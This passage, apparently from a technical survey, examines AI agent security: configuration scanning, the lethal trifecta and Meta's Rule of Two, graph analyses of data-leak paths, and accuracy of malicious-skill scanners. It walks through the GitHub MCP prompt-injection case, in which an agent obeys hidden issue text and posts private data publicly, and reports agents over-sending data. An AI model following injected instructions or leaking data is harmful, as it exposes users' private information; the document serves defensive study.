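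Larger collections of files would give better evidence about declarations but would not show how people use them. For *MCP-Eco*, Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) collected 9,200 MCP declarations from public repositories and linked about two thirds of them to particular servers. They warn that their counts measure configured connections, not use. They also list the frequency of version pinning as a question for future research, so another team could use their data to check the Red Hat rate on a different sample.

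### How often a person agreed with the labels

The author who judged cases by hand agreed with the study's earlier labels 93.3% of the time, but agreement was only 70.7% on the pairs that a language model had judged.

Both percentages include agreement that would have occurred by chance. McHugh's 2012 article on reliability credits the statistician Jacob Cohen with pointing out that people who merely guess will still agree on some answers. If two reviewers each accept 90% of alerts at random, they will both accept 81% and both reject 1%, so they will agree on 82% without reading any of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

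κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two reviewers in the example agreed on 91% of alerts, kappa would be 0.5, because their agreement would be halfway between chance and perfect.

The study reports a kappa of 0.76 overall and 0.23 for the pairs judged by a model. The kappa formula then gives the approximate agreement expected by chance.

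| Pairs | Observed agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reviewed pairs | 93.3% | About 72% | 0.76 |
| Pairs judged by a model | 70.7% | About 62% | 0.23 |

On the model-judged pairs, the author and the model agreed only about nine percentage points more often than they would by chance. The high overall figure is therefore weak evidence of the model's reliability on cases that require judgment.

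A low kappa doesn't show which side was wrong. The author knew the scanner well, which may have influenced the verdicts, and no second person reviewed the same cases independently. The manual review also covered the original, broader set of categories, and nobody repeated it after correcting the find error.

The disagreement probably has little effect on the rates for the three exposures. The model-assisted review removed no pairs for broad execution grants or broad skill preapprovals, and only 12 for unpinned packages. Restoring all 12 would raise that rate from 9.8% to 10.2%. The model may also have accepted some pairs it should have rejected, but deciding whether a declaration fixes a package version usually takes little judgment.

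### Alerts about data leaks, and what the study did not measure

The researchers also tried a graph rule, which links parts of a configuration to look for a path from a credential to the network. It flagged six repositories for a possible data leak, but none of the alerts established a leak. In five cases, the software was using a key with the service that had issued it, as intended. In the sixth, the rule misclassified token counting as access to a credential, probably because "token" can mean either a piece of text or an access key.

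A link between two components shows only that one can call the other. To confirm a leak, the researchers would have needed evidence that sensitive data moved along the path.

The study doesn't measure what share of the real problems the scanner found, because nobody systematically searched the unflagged repositories for ones it missed. The scanner had gaps, since its rules for broad permissions left out some build tools that can run code and some permissions for Git, the program developers use to track changes. The researchers also don't know how many false alarms remain. The share of these setups with a real security weakness could therefore be higher or lower than 15.4%.

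The researchers also ran no attacks, and their data don't show whether anyone had exploited the 409 setups. A maintainer may have intended a broad permission and may run the agent only in a sandbox. Checking this would require asking the maintainers or examining the machines where the agents run.

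## Finding dangerous combinations of tools

The Red Hat researchers counted each exposure separately, except when they used the graph rule that produced their six unconfirmed leak alerts. A reviewer who only checks tools separately can approve every one and still end up with an unsafe agent. Suppose a company's agent can read web pages, search the internal wiki and post in a chat channel shared with suppliers. Each tool has an obvious use and may be configured correctly. But a hidden instruction on a web page could lead the agent to look up the company's price limits in the wiki and post them in the shared channel.

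### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", named this combination in June 2025. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all three of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

This kind of theft fails if any of them is missing, because the attacker can't instruct the agent, finds nothing worth stealing, or never receives what the agent has read.

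The ability to send data out is the easiest of the three capabilities to overlook. Willison includes any tool that can request a web address, even just to load an image, and any link the user might click. A single tool can also provide more than one of the capabilities, and a mail tool that reads and sends messages may provide all three.

Vendors usually fixed such flaws in their own products by blocking the route by which data could leave. A user who combines tools from several developers can't rely on such a fix, because no single vendor controls the combination. Willison therefore advises these users to avoid the trifecta entirely. He distrusts filters sold as protection, since a product that stops 95% of attacks would count as a failure in web security.

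### Meta's Rule of Two

Four months later, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned Willison's warning into a design rule and also borrowed from Chromium's similarly named policy. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Exposure to untrusted content | [A] "An agent can process untrustworthy inputs" |
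| Access | Access to private data | [B] "An agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data" |
| Effect | A way to send data out | [C] "An agent can change state or communicate externally" |
| Where it applies | The agent's combined tools | One session, meaning one fresh context |
| If a task needs all three | Avoid the combination | Require a person's approval or another reliable check |

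Every agent with the trifecta also has all three of Meta's properties, but an agent can have Meta's properties without the trifecta. Suppose an agent reads support tickets from the public and can cancel orders in the company's database, but can't send data out, so it lacks the third part of the trifecta. It still has all three of Meta's properties, because the database is a sensitive system and canceling an order changes its state.

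Meta is also more permissive about what an owner may do with such an agent. Its example is an email assistant that summarizes new mail, searches old mail and sends replies. The owner can make it safer in three ways:

- **Limit the input, leaving B and C.** The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders.
- **Limit the access, leaving A and C.** It works in a test environment without sensitive data.
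- **Limit the effect, leaving A and B.** It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft.

None of these is airtight. A trusted sender may forward a stranger's text, for example, or lose control of an account.

An agent may also switch between configurations during a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the internet, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. It has to lose that ability first because any hostile text from the web is still in its context when it reads the internal data.

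Memory complicates the one-session limit, because notes the agent saves while reading mail from strangers bring untrusted input into later sessions. A reviewer should count those notes as untrusted input, under A.

### The GitHub MCP case

In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* showed how an attacker could use GitHub's official MCP server to steal private data. GitHub hosts software projects in public or private repositories. In a public repository, anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, and anyone can read the pull requests, which propose changes to the project's files.

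The researchers used demonstration repositories and Claude Opus 4, then a new model. A user had connected the server to an account with one public repository, containing a simple game, and several private ones. The attack ran as follows:

1. The attacker filed an issue with hidden instructions in the public repository.
2. The user asked the agent to look at that repository's open issues.
3. The agent read the issue, followed the instructions and read the private repositories.
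4. The agent opened a pull request in the public repository that contained the private information.

The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. Every tool did what its developer intended. Invariant Labs stresses that the server's code had no flaw and that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server.

| What the agent could do | Trifecta | Rule of Two | What allowed it |
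|---|---|---|---|
| Read issues in the public repository | Untrusted content | A | Anyone could file an issue |
| Read the private repositories | Private data | B | The connection covered the whole account |
| Open a pull request in the public repository | A way out | C | The connection allowed writing |

In words, the path is: public issue → model → private repositories → model → public pull request.

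Removing any one capability breaks this path, but the drawbacks differ. If the agent can't read strangers' issues, it can't do what the user asked. If it can't write to public repositories, it can still report on the issues but can't propose fixes, and the owner has to block every tool that can post publicly. The best capability to remove is access to the private repositories. With a credential for the public repository only, the agent can still do what the user asked, and although the model may still follow the attacker's instructions, it can't read anything private.

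For users who need both kinds of repository, Invariant Labs suggests a rule that limits each session to one repository. The rule blocks the third step, because the agent has already used the public repository. It also blocks legitimate tasks that involve two repositories, such as copying a fix from one to the other.

DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that developers can avoid the problem by checking each action carefully, but that the researchers suspected many choose "always allow".

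In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its server would check tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. The check protects credentials, but it probably would not have stopped the leak in the demonstration, which exposed a salary rather than an access token.

### How programs search for dangerous paths

A reviewer can label three capabilities by hand, but the number of combinations grows quickly. An agent with n tools has 2ⁿ possible sets of tools, which is 1,024 for ten tools and more than a billion for thirty. Programs avoid going through every set by building a graph:

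1. List the agent's tools and the other places where it reads or stores data.
2. Label each one according to whether it brings in untrusted content, reads private data, changes something or sends data out.
3. Draw a link wherever the output of one could become the input of another.
4. Search for forbidden paths, such as one from untrusted content through private data to an outside recipient.

When there is a single agent with no restrictions, the model can use any tool's result in any later call, so nearly every tool connects to every other. The links then add little information, and the program only has to check whether all three labels are present. The graph matters more when several agents hand work to each other, when tools share data without involving the model, or when some calls need approval.

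Invariant Labs was among the first to offer such a program. In July 2025, by then part of Snyk, it announced toxic flow analysis as a preview in its scanner, MCP-scan (Invariant Labs, 2025). A toxic flow is a sequence of steps in which an agent takes in an attacker's instructions, reads sensitive data and sends it out. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* notes that no single step has to be malicious. The program labels each tool by its trustworthiness, the sensitivity of its data and whether it could send data out, then scores the sequences that would violate security. Snyk's *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) adds that the program can combine the configuration with records of agents in use. Neither announcement gives any measurement of accuracy.

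AgentFlow, the scanner that traces prompts to sensitive tools, also records approvals in its graph. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a research agent can search the web and hand work to a second agent that sends email. The mail tool always requires approval, so the graph includes an approval step on the path to it. However, AgentFlow's formula for finding risky paths counts a tool as reachable even if the path includes an approval step, so a reviewer has to check each reported path for one.

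### How ACaM works

A program that labels tools by their descriptions will miss whatever the descriptions leave out. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather tool that returns a real forecast but also sends a credentials file to an outsider. It cites earlier studies that found mismatches between description and code in 10% to 13% of the cases examined.

ACaM, published in November 2026 by researchers at Pennsylvania State University and IBM, analyzes the agent's Python code rather than the tools' descriptions. It uses static analysis, including tracing untrusted data through the program, for most questions. It uses a language model only for questions that depend on what the code means, such as whether a condition checks a user's privileges or just their preferred language.

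The researchers illustrate the method with an agent that has two harmless-looking tools. One fetches news and leaves its access key in a store that both tools share. The other sends everything in that store to a service that saves the user's preferences. Neither description mentions that the preferences service will receive the key. ACaM finds the leak in five stages:

1. **Map the agent.** ACaM identifies the tools and every channel through which data moves, such as files, web requests and shared stores. It gives each channel a starting label of public, internal or secret. The news key is secret and the shared store is internal. A language model may raise a label but never lower it.
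2. **List the properties to check.** Nineteen properties apply to every agent, such as whether a component reads secrets or runs code that the model wrote. A language model proposes more for the particular agent, including here the possible passing of a secret through the shared store.
3. **Trace the data.** The news tool writes the key to the shared store, so the store's label changes to secret. ACaM tracks secrets on their way out separately from untrusted data on its way in, because a single scale from public to secret would lose the origin of untrusted text once it mixed with sensitive data.
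4. **Fill in the properties.** Static analysis fixes every value that follows directly from the code, and the language model can't change those. If a value depends on another component, ACaM records a condition. The preferences tool leaks a secret only if the news tool puts one in the store.
5. **Resolve the conditions.** ACaM applies what it knows across the whole agent, repeating until nothing changes. The news tool does put a secret in the store, so the preferences tool does leak one.

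A program then searches the finished graph for nine kinds of dangerous path, without using a language model. Here it finds a path from the access key through the news tool, the shared store and the preferences tool to an outside service. Since the tools pass the key through the store, the key never has to appear in the model's context.

### ACaM's results

The researchers collected 43 agents from public GitHub repositories, nine of which were multi-agent systems. To create tests with known answers, they took ten of the 43 and made 14 altered versions with hidden leaks, leaving the tool descriptions unchanged. They labeled the correct properties of all 24 by hand.

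| Test | ACaM | Static analysis alone | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of 24 agents (F1) | 0.983 | 0.934 | 0.814 |
| Planted leaks in 14 agents (score) | 0.980 | 0.342 | 0.903 |

Static analysis alone means ACaM without its language model in the first row, and Pysa, a general analyzer for Python, in the second. The score for planted leaks is based on seven facts about each leak, including the secret, the way out and the order of steps between them:

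Score = (facts fully correct + 0.5 × facts partly correct) / 7

The language models usually identified the secret and how it could leak, but they gave a wrong or incomplete order of steps 40% of the time, compared with 7% for ACaM. The comparison favored the language models, because the researchers tried several ways of prompting them and used the best result for each agent. However, ACaM's lead on planted leaks was only about half a fact per leak. The researchers also planted the leaks themselves, a limitation the test shares with Agent Audit's benchmark.

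ACaM then examined all 43 agents without planted leaks. It found 123 critical paths, of which 107 lead to code execution and 16 expose secrets. The researchers confirmed by hand that each exists in the code. They also reported about 1,800 less severe paths that a language model had checked. Of these, 1,692 were paths for indirect prompt injection, or about 39 per agent. Many agents need to read outside content, so an owner can't tell from such a long list what to fix first. ACaM and the checker used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so both could make the same mistakes, just as the two programs in the Red Hat study shared a mistaken rule.

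Ten working exploits, run on local copies with made-up data, are the best evidence that some of these paths are dangerous. Six let an attacker run any code. In two of those six, the agent loads a tampered file at startup, before the model makes any decision, so even a model that resisted every injection would not prevent the attack. The researchers chose which findings to exploit, so the ten don't show what share of the other paths an attacker could use.

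An analysis costs about $0.77 and takes a minute on average, so a developer could repeat it after every significant change. But ACaM covers only Python and needs the source code, so it can't examine a remote MCP server whose operator keeps the code private. If ACaM can't resolve part of the code, it records the result as unknown instead of safe. It can still miss a secret if the agent builds a file's location while running, because ACaM then treats the file as non-secret.

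### How often data follows a possible path

A path in a graph shows only what an agent could do, so *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph and then runs the agent along its paths to see what it does. It tests for over-exposure, in which an agent sends out more data than the task requires. This can happen even without an attacker. For example, a user asks an agent to email a payment date to an auditor, and the agent sends the whole record, including the card number.

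AgentRaft compares the inputs and outputs of each pair of tools to see whether one could supply data to the other. A language model then reads the descriptions and discards pairs that make no sense. For each path from private data to an outside recipient, AgentRaft writes realistic requests, runs them and examines what the agent sends:

Over-exposed data = data sent − (data the user asked to send ∪ data the task needs)

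Only data from the original private source counts. Three language models vote on what the task needs.

In four test agents, AgentRaft reported over-exposure on 319 of 474 paths, and people confirmed 295 of the reports, a precision of 92.5%. The researchers then tested five real agents, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, with the same tools and the same underlying model. Data moved along the intended path in 2,337 tests. The agent sent too much data in 759 of these tests (32.5%) and only what it should in the rest.

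The five agents also behaved differently. Claude Code sent too much in 11.7% of the runs that followed the intended path, compared with 33.6% for Codex. Since the tools and the model were the same, the difference must come mainly from the scaffolding. A graph of the tools alone couldn't predict this difference because it would be identical for all five agents.

These rates don't measure leaks in everyday use, because the researchers designed the requests to send agents along particular paths. They don't measure attacks either. An attacker would try to make the agent send as much as possible, so a path that carried only the right data in these tests may still be dangerous.

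| Approach | Where it gets its information | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic flow analysis | Configuration, tools and servers, and optionally records of use | Sequences of tool calls that could violate security |
| ACaM | The agent's code | Paths that the code permits |
| AgentRaft | Tool inputs, outputs and descriptions, then test runs | Paths on which the agent sent too much |

AgentRaft can cover tools whose code is private, but a false tool description can make its results wrong. ACaM avoids that problem only where the code is available. An owner who has the code could use ACaM to find possible paths, then a test like AgentRaft's to see which of them carry too much data.

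*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a record called Agent-BOM, a graph with one layer describing what the agent can do and another describing the states that arise while it runs. Links between the layers would let an investigator compare a possible path with what happened.

Any graph can also go out of date. Barke and Murali point out that an agent may change its own memory, instructions or code while it works, which alters its later behavior. The owner therefore has to rebuild the graph after any such change or any change to a tool.

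### When a useful agent needs all three

Many of the agents people most want have all three properties. An email assistant that can't read strangers' mail, search the inbox or send replies is much less useful. Willison's advice, if applied strictly, rules out an assistant that does all three.

One option is to restrict the data instead of the tools. Barke and Murali include a ban on sending any message derived from a confidential source among the rules that software could check. An agent under this rule could keep its mail tool and still answer ordinary questions. But it is hard to determine what a message derives from. Once the model has read a confidential file, anything it writes might reflect that file, so a program that enforced the rule strictly would have to block every later message in the session.

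Meta mainly recommends letting the agent work freely until the risky step, then asking a person to approve it. In the GitHub case, the user could let the agent read issues without asking but require approval before it posts anything publicly. The approval request has to show the full text and where it will be posted, or the user won't notice that the text includes the salary.

Meta acknowledges that users may confirm warnings blindly and that approval works poorly for some agents, such as those that run in the background. It is looking into automated oversight for these cases. Claude Code's classifiers already make many of these decisions, and Willison noted in 2026 that this auto mode had become the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Whether this meets Meta's demand for a reliable check depends on how often the classifiers miss an attack. By Willison's standard, a 5% miss rate would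 be far too high.

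## How accurate skill scanners are

Marketplaces scan the skills people upload and show the results to anyone thinking of installing one. For *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) collected 84,560 results from NVIDIA's SkillSpector scanner on the ClawHub marketplace. SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the skills. Researchers who checked marketplace skills by hand have confirmed fewer than 2% as malicious, so most of these warnings probably concern harmless skills or honest mistakes.

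### Kinds of detector

| Kind | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Suspicious text, commands and data flows in the files | Almost nothing per skill |
| Language model | What the instructions and code mean, compared with the skill's stated purpose | Model use for every skill, usually more for longer ones |
| Running in isolation | Commands, connections and file changes while an agent uses the skill | Often minutes per skill, plus a sandbox and an agent |
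| Mixture | Two or more of the above | The combined cost of its parts |

**Pattern rules** always give the same result for the same files, and a reviewer can see which rule matched. Some rules look for combinations, such as code that reads a secret and also contacts the network. But a rule can't distinguish a skill whose purpose is to send files to a server from one that steals them. Antivirus services such as VirusTotal similarly look for files and addresses already associated with malware.

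Scanners that use **language models** can check code against a skill's stated purpose. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard uses a model to read the files, compare the skill's description with what its code does, and then review the findings to remove false alarms. It starts from a score of 100 and subtracts points for each remaining finding. Yang and colleagues counted a skill as blocked if it scored 60 or below, and one serious finding is enough to lower the score that far. Accuracy depends heavily on the model. On one set of skills from public marketplaces, AI-Infra-Guard's F1 was 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4 and 0.79 with Qwen3.6.

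Running a skill shows only what it does in that run. If the harmful step needs a particular account or input that the run lacks, the skill may appear harmless.

Scanners that combine rules with a model differ in whether the model can remove findings. In Cisco's scanner, the model can add findings or raise their severity, but it can't remove what the rules found. A model's mistake therefore never removes a correct finding, but every false alarm from the rules also stays. In SkillSpector, a final model pass keeps only the findings it confirms, which can remove false alarms but risks removing real threats too.

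### MalSkillBench

In *MalSkillBench* (June 2026), Guo, Jia and colleagues tested nine scanners in 12 configurations on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills.

Only 703 of the malicious skills came from public marketplaces. The researchers generated another 3,214 with a language model, keeping a skill only if an agent in a sandbox showed signs of the intended attack. For prompt injections, they also kept skills when the agent noticed the attack and refused. The remaining 27 came from the scanners' own test files. The benign skills were the most downloaded ones on ClawHub and had passed the marketplace's screening.

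| Scanner | Recall | Benign skills flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 937 (23.4%) | 80.5% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 (36.6%) | 71.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 620 (15.5%) | 84.6% |
| Cisco, rules only | 35.6% | 384 (9.6%) | 78.5% |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 82 (2.1%) | 93.2% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 (0.1%) | 99.5% |

The scanners that use language models found most of the attacks, but they also flagged many benign skills that install programs, run commands or ask for access tokens. Snyk and VirusTotal raised few false alarms because they react to more specific signs, which most of the malicious skills didn't have.

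Prompt injections, which are attacks written as instructions, were harder for most scanners to detect than attacks in code. Among the generated skills, AI-Infra-Guard found 99.2% of the code attacks but 74.8% of the prompt injections. The detailed results put Sentry's recall on prompt injections at 97.6%, although the paper's abstract says that even the strongest detector collapses on them.

Guo and colleagues also tried to build a skill scanner from existing tools by pairing software package scanners with prompt injection filters. When an alert from either tool was enough to flag a skill, the pairs with the highest recall flagged nearly every benign skill. When both tools had to agree, most pairs missed nearly all the attacks. The researchers explain that whether a skill is malicious usually depends on how its code relates to its instructions and purpose, which neither type of tool examines.

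### Results on skills from the wild

The results looked quite different on the 703 skills that attackers had actually published.

| Scanner | Recall on all 3,944 | Recall on the 703 wild skills |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 77.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% |

VirusTotal's two figures imply that it detected only about 7% of the other 3,241 skills. It did well on the wild skills because they were so similar. Of these, 86.6% were meant to deliver malware, and 81% were uploaded by just two accounts. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the malware-delivery skills but only three of the 33 that stole credentials.

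Guo and colleagues write that Cisco's scanner and VirusTotal lead on the wild skills, but their breakdown by type of attack implies that Sentry's scanner found between 92% and 96% of the wild attacks, more than VirusTotal. The two scanners that found the most wild attacks were also the two best on the whole benchmark, though the lower rankings differed a lot between the two.

The wild collection also contains many duplicates, so a scanner that recognizes one widely copied skill gets credit for it many times. When Yang and colleagues removed the duplicates, the 703 skills shrank to 193, of which they confirmed 148 as malicious.

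Neither set gives a neutral measure of recall. The wild skills test how well a scanner detects a few recent campaigns, and the generated skills are spread evenly across attack types that real attackers may rarely use.

A scanner can also learn features specific to its training collection instead of the signs of an attack. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined 13 public sources into a set of 9,740 skills and trained simple text classifiers on it. The best classifier flagged 9.4% of benign test skills when they came from the same sources as the training skills. On skills from sources not used in training, it still caught 95.6% of the malicious ones but flagged 62.4% of the benign ones, apparently because it had learned to treat an unfamiliar writing style as a sign of malice.

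### What an alert means when malicious skills are rare

MalSkillBench contains almost as many malicious skills as benign ones, so its precision figures don't apply to a marketplace. The following example is an illustration. Suppose that 1% of a marketplace's 10,000 skills are malicious, and that Sentry's scanner performs as it did in the benchmark:

- Of the 100 malicious skills, it flags about 98.
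- Of the 9,900 benign skills, it flags 23.4%, or about 2,319.
- Of the roughly 2,417 flagged skills, about 4% are malicious.

In general, if p is the share of skills that are malicious, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate, then

Precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Published measurements of p, the share of skills that are malicious, vary. Liu and colleagues confirmed 0.16% of skills on two community registries as malicious. At that rate, only about 0.7% of the skills Sentry's scanner flags would be malicious. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 627 confirmed malicious skills among 66,157 on ClawHub in April 2026. That is 0.95%, close to the value in the illustration, and at that rate 3.9% of flagged skills would be malicious.

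| Scanner | Precision if 1% are malicious | Precision if 0.16% are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 4.1% | 0.7% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| Snyk | 12.4% | 2.2% |
| VirusTotal | 69% | 26% |

VirusTotal's figures probably overstate its accuracy. They depend on only four false alarms, and the benign skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which uses VirusTotal. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of 12,213 skills across ClawHub.

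A scan with low precision can still be useful. In the illustration, about 7,583 skills pass Sentry's scan, and only one or two of them are malicious. A marketplace could examine the 2,417 flagged skills more closely and catch nearly all the malicious ones. But it can't treat an alert as proof that a skill is malicious.

### Why scanners disagree

One way to reduce false alarms would be to trust only the alerts that several scanners share. To test how often scanners share alerts, Holzbauer and colleagues compared five of them on 27,111 skills from skills.sh in March 2026. Three were the marketplace's own (Snyk, Socket and Agent Trust Hub), and the other two were Cisco's scanner and the researchers' own check, which used GPT-5.3.

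At least one of the five scanners flagged 8,402 of the skills, but 6,032 of those (72%) had an alert from only one. Two scanners flagged 1,629 skills, three flagged 540, four flagged 168 and all five flagged 33.

Some of the overlap may also be coincidence. The GPT-based check flagged 33% of the skills that Cisco's scanner had flagged, but it flagged 27.3% of skills.sh skills overall, so the overlap might have been almost as large even if the two tools' results were unrelated.

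The scanners also look for different things. *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted four scanners' reports on 386 skills into common categories that describe how an attack or weakness works. Only one scanner reported the risk in 79.9% of cases. The figure was 82.4% for three scanners on 317 malicious skills, so scanners can agree that a skill is dangerous and still give different reasons.

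One of the 386 skills sends voice messages and passes an access token to a script on the command line. Snyk's scanner rated this a serious risk to credentials and blocked the skill. SkillSpector reported that the skill lacked user warnings but passed it. Socket and Agent Trust Hub also passed it and reported no problem with credentials. All four results are consistent with a skill that handles a token carelessly but isn't an attack, though a user who sees only "block" or "pass" can't tell which it is.

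Yang and colleagues examined individual errors by hand. Many false alarms came from scanners that flagged a sensitive operation, such as reading a key, without checking whether the skill needed it. Other false alarms came from classifying a vulnerability or poor documentation as malicious, or from flagging a harmless use of a word such as "ignore". Some scanners counted files they had failed to inspect as evidence against the skill.

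Scanners missed some attacks because no rule covered the behavior. In other cases, the scanner found the malicious instruction but rated its severity too low to block it, or a language model identified the threat but then classified it as harmless or outside its task.

Some of these errors are easy to reduce. The researchers rewrote the instructions of skill-vetter, a community tool that guides a coding agent through a review, to address the mistakes they had found. Its average F1 improved in eight of nine tests, by up to 22.7 percentage points. No marketplace in the study used skill-vetter, although even before the change it had the best overall F1 of the six scanners tested when run with Qwen3.6. In that setup, it missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of benign ones.

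### What repository context changes

Most scanners look at a skill by itself, although many skills belong to a larger software project. A skill that uploads files to a cloud service looks less suspicious in a project whose documentation and code are about that service.

Holzbauer and colleagues tested whether this context could explain alerts:

1. They selected skills that both Cisco's scanner and their GPT-based check had rated as high risk, and drew a random sample of 3,000 combinations of skill and repository.
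2. They downloaded the repositories, which worked for 2,887 of the combinations.
3. A language model compared each skill with excerpts from the project's documentation and code. It judged whether they fitted together and whether the repository itself looked malicious.
4. The researchers combined this judgment with facts such as the project's age, activity and popularity, which counted for 30% of a final context score.

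Only 15 of the 2,887 combinations (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The method costs about one cent per skill, or a fifth of that when the model provider can reuse text it has already processed.

Some of the 2,872 skills cleared in the drop from 2,887 to 15 could still be malicious. A skill remained suspicious only if its repository also looked suspicious, so the method could clear a malicious skill in an otherwise ordinary project. An attacker who controls the repository can also write documentation that matches the skill. Two reviewers checked 18 of the flagged repositories by hand and judged all of them benign, but a sample that small is compatible with up to about 15% being malicious.

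Still, the result supports Yang and colleagues' explanation that scanners often flag sensitive operations without considering their purpose. It doesn't cover skills hosted on ClawHub itself, which the researchers left out because those skills had no GitHub repository to compare.

### Attention, program analysis and hybrid detection

Three newer methods combine different kinds of evidence to find more attacks or to reduce the cost and number of false alarms.

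Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, described the first in June. When a language model reads a text, it calculates attention weights, which determine how much each word influences the processing of the others. The researchers reasoned that an injected instruction can work only if it attracts a model's attention. Their detector, Locate-and-Judge, uses this to decide what to examine:

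1. A program splits the skill into headings, paragraphs, list items and blocks of code.
2. A very small model reads the whole skill, and the program ranks the pieces by the attention they attract.
3. A larger model judges only the top five pieces, each with a little surrounding text.
4. The detector flags the skill if any piece scores above a fixed threshold.

In a laboratory test with 21 malicious and 120 benign skills, a scanner that ranked the pieces of each skill and had a judge examine only some of them caught 11 of the attacks (52.4%) and raised no false alarms. The same judge caught 10 when it examined every piece, so ranking reduced the amount of reading without lowering the number of attacks caught.

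The researchers then used Locate-and-Judge to scan 134,934 marketplace skills for an estimated $34, compared with $76 for having the judge read every skill in full. They reviewed 359 skills flagged by one or both methods and confirmed 131 as malicious. They report a precision of 83%, but this excludes 80 offensive security tools and 121 skills on which the reviewers disagreed. Of all the skills reviewed, 36% were confirmed malicious. Locate-and-Judge found 109 of the 131 and full reading found 81, but the number of malicious skills that both methods missed is unknown.

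Zhao and colleagues' method, from October, applies program analysis to instructions as well as code. They illustrate the need for it with a skill that edits presentations. Its instructions tell the agent to run a "backup" script after each edit, and the script sends the finished presentation to a stranger's server. The instruction looks like good practice, and many legitimate scripts upload files, so the attack is clear only when a reviewer considers both. Their scanner, SCS, connects the two:

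1. A language model translates each instruction into simple program steps, such as "read this file" or "run this script".
2. The scanner links these steps to the skill's real code in a single graph.
3. It tracks where each piece of data came from, how sensitive it is and which operations have handled it.
4. Mostly fixed rules then flag dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data reaching a network request.

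In tests with five language models on 117 malicious and 117 benign skills, SCS had an average recall of 95.2% and an average precision of 80.2%, which means it flagged about 24% of the benign skills. AI-Infra-Guard had slightly higher precision (82.0%) but found only 84.3% of the malicious skills and used four times as many tokens. SCS's recall also varied less between models, from 89.7% to 98.3%, compared with 61.5% to 94.0% for AI-Infra-Guard.

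SCS flagged 2,473 of the 66,157 ClawHub skills, and Zhao and colleagues confirmed 627 of these as malicious after running the flagged skills and reviewing them by hand. That precision of 25% is far better than the test results suggested. If SCS had flagged benign skills as often as in the test, it would have raised about 16,000 alerts. The test included many of the most-installed skills, which may do more sensitive things than ordinary ones, so calculations based on such tests, including the illustration with Sentry's scanner, may overestimate false alarms. But SkillSpector gave warnings on nearly half of ClawHub, so some scanners do raise alerts as often on a real marketplace as such tests suggest.

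*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, November 2026) describes a hybrid method that adds evidence from running the skill. An agent tries out the skill in a sandbox for up to five minutes, skips anything dangerous and records what it skipped. Several language models then assess this record together with the pattern-rule results and the skill's text. The researchers measured what each kind of evidence contributed on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills.

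| Evidence given to the models | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Benign skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Skill text only | 54 | 21 |
| Text and pattern rules | 28 | 3 |
| Text and sandbox record | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

The sandbox record helped most. However, the agent in the sandbox was Claude Opus 4.8, while Qwen models made the final decision. The record included Claude's reasons for skipping an instruction, so part of the improvement may come from Claude's judgment of the skill, not from observing the skill's behavior.

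One of the five false alarms was a research tool whose documentation includes an instruction to run the vendor's installation script. The sandbox score was below the threshold for malware, and the system had judged the installation harmless in one of its own findings. It still classified the tool as malware, with a score of 92 out of 100. Despite having more evidence, the system made the usual mistake of treating a sensitive operation as an attack.

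| Method | Test set | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etteib and colleagues, June | 21 malicious, 120 benign | 52.4% | 0% |
| Zhao and colleagues, October | 117 malicious, 117 benign | 95.2% | About 24% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues, November | 80 malicious, 60 benign | 85% | 8.3% |

The attention method suits a first pass over a whole marketplace, where cost and false alarms matter most. SCS misses the fewest attacks but needs a second check. The hybrid method's accuracy falls between theirs, and it is slow, with its final stage alone taking a median of almost two minutes. If 1% of skills were malicious, about 9% of the hybrid method's alerts would be correct, roughly twice the share for Sentry's scanner. However, the hybrid method's false positive rate was measured on only 60 skills and could plausibly be from 4% to 18%.

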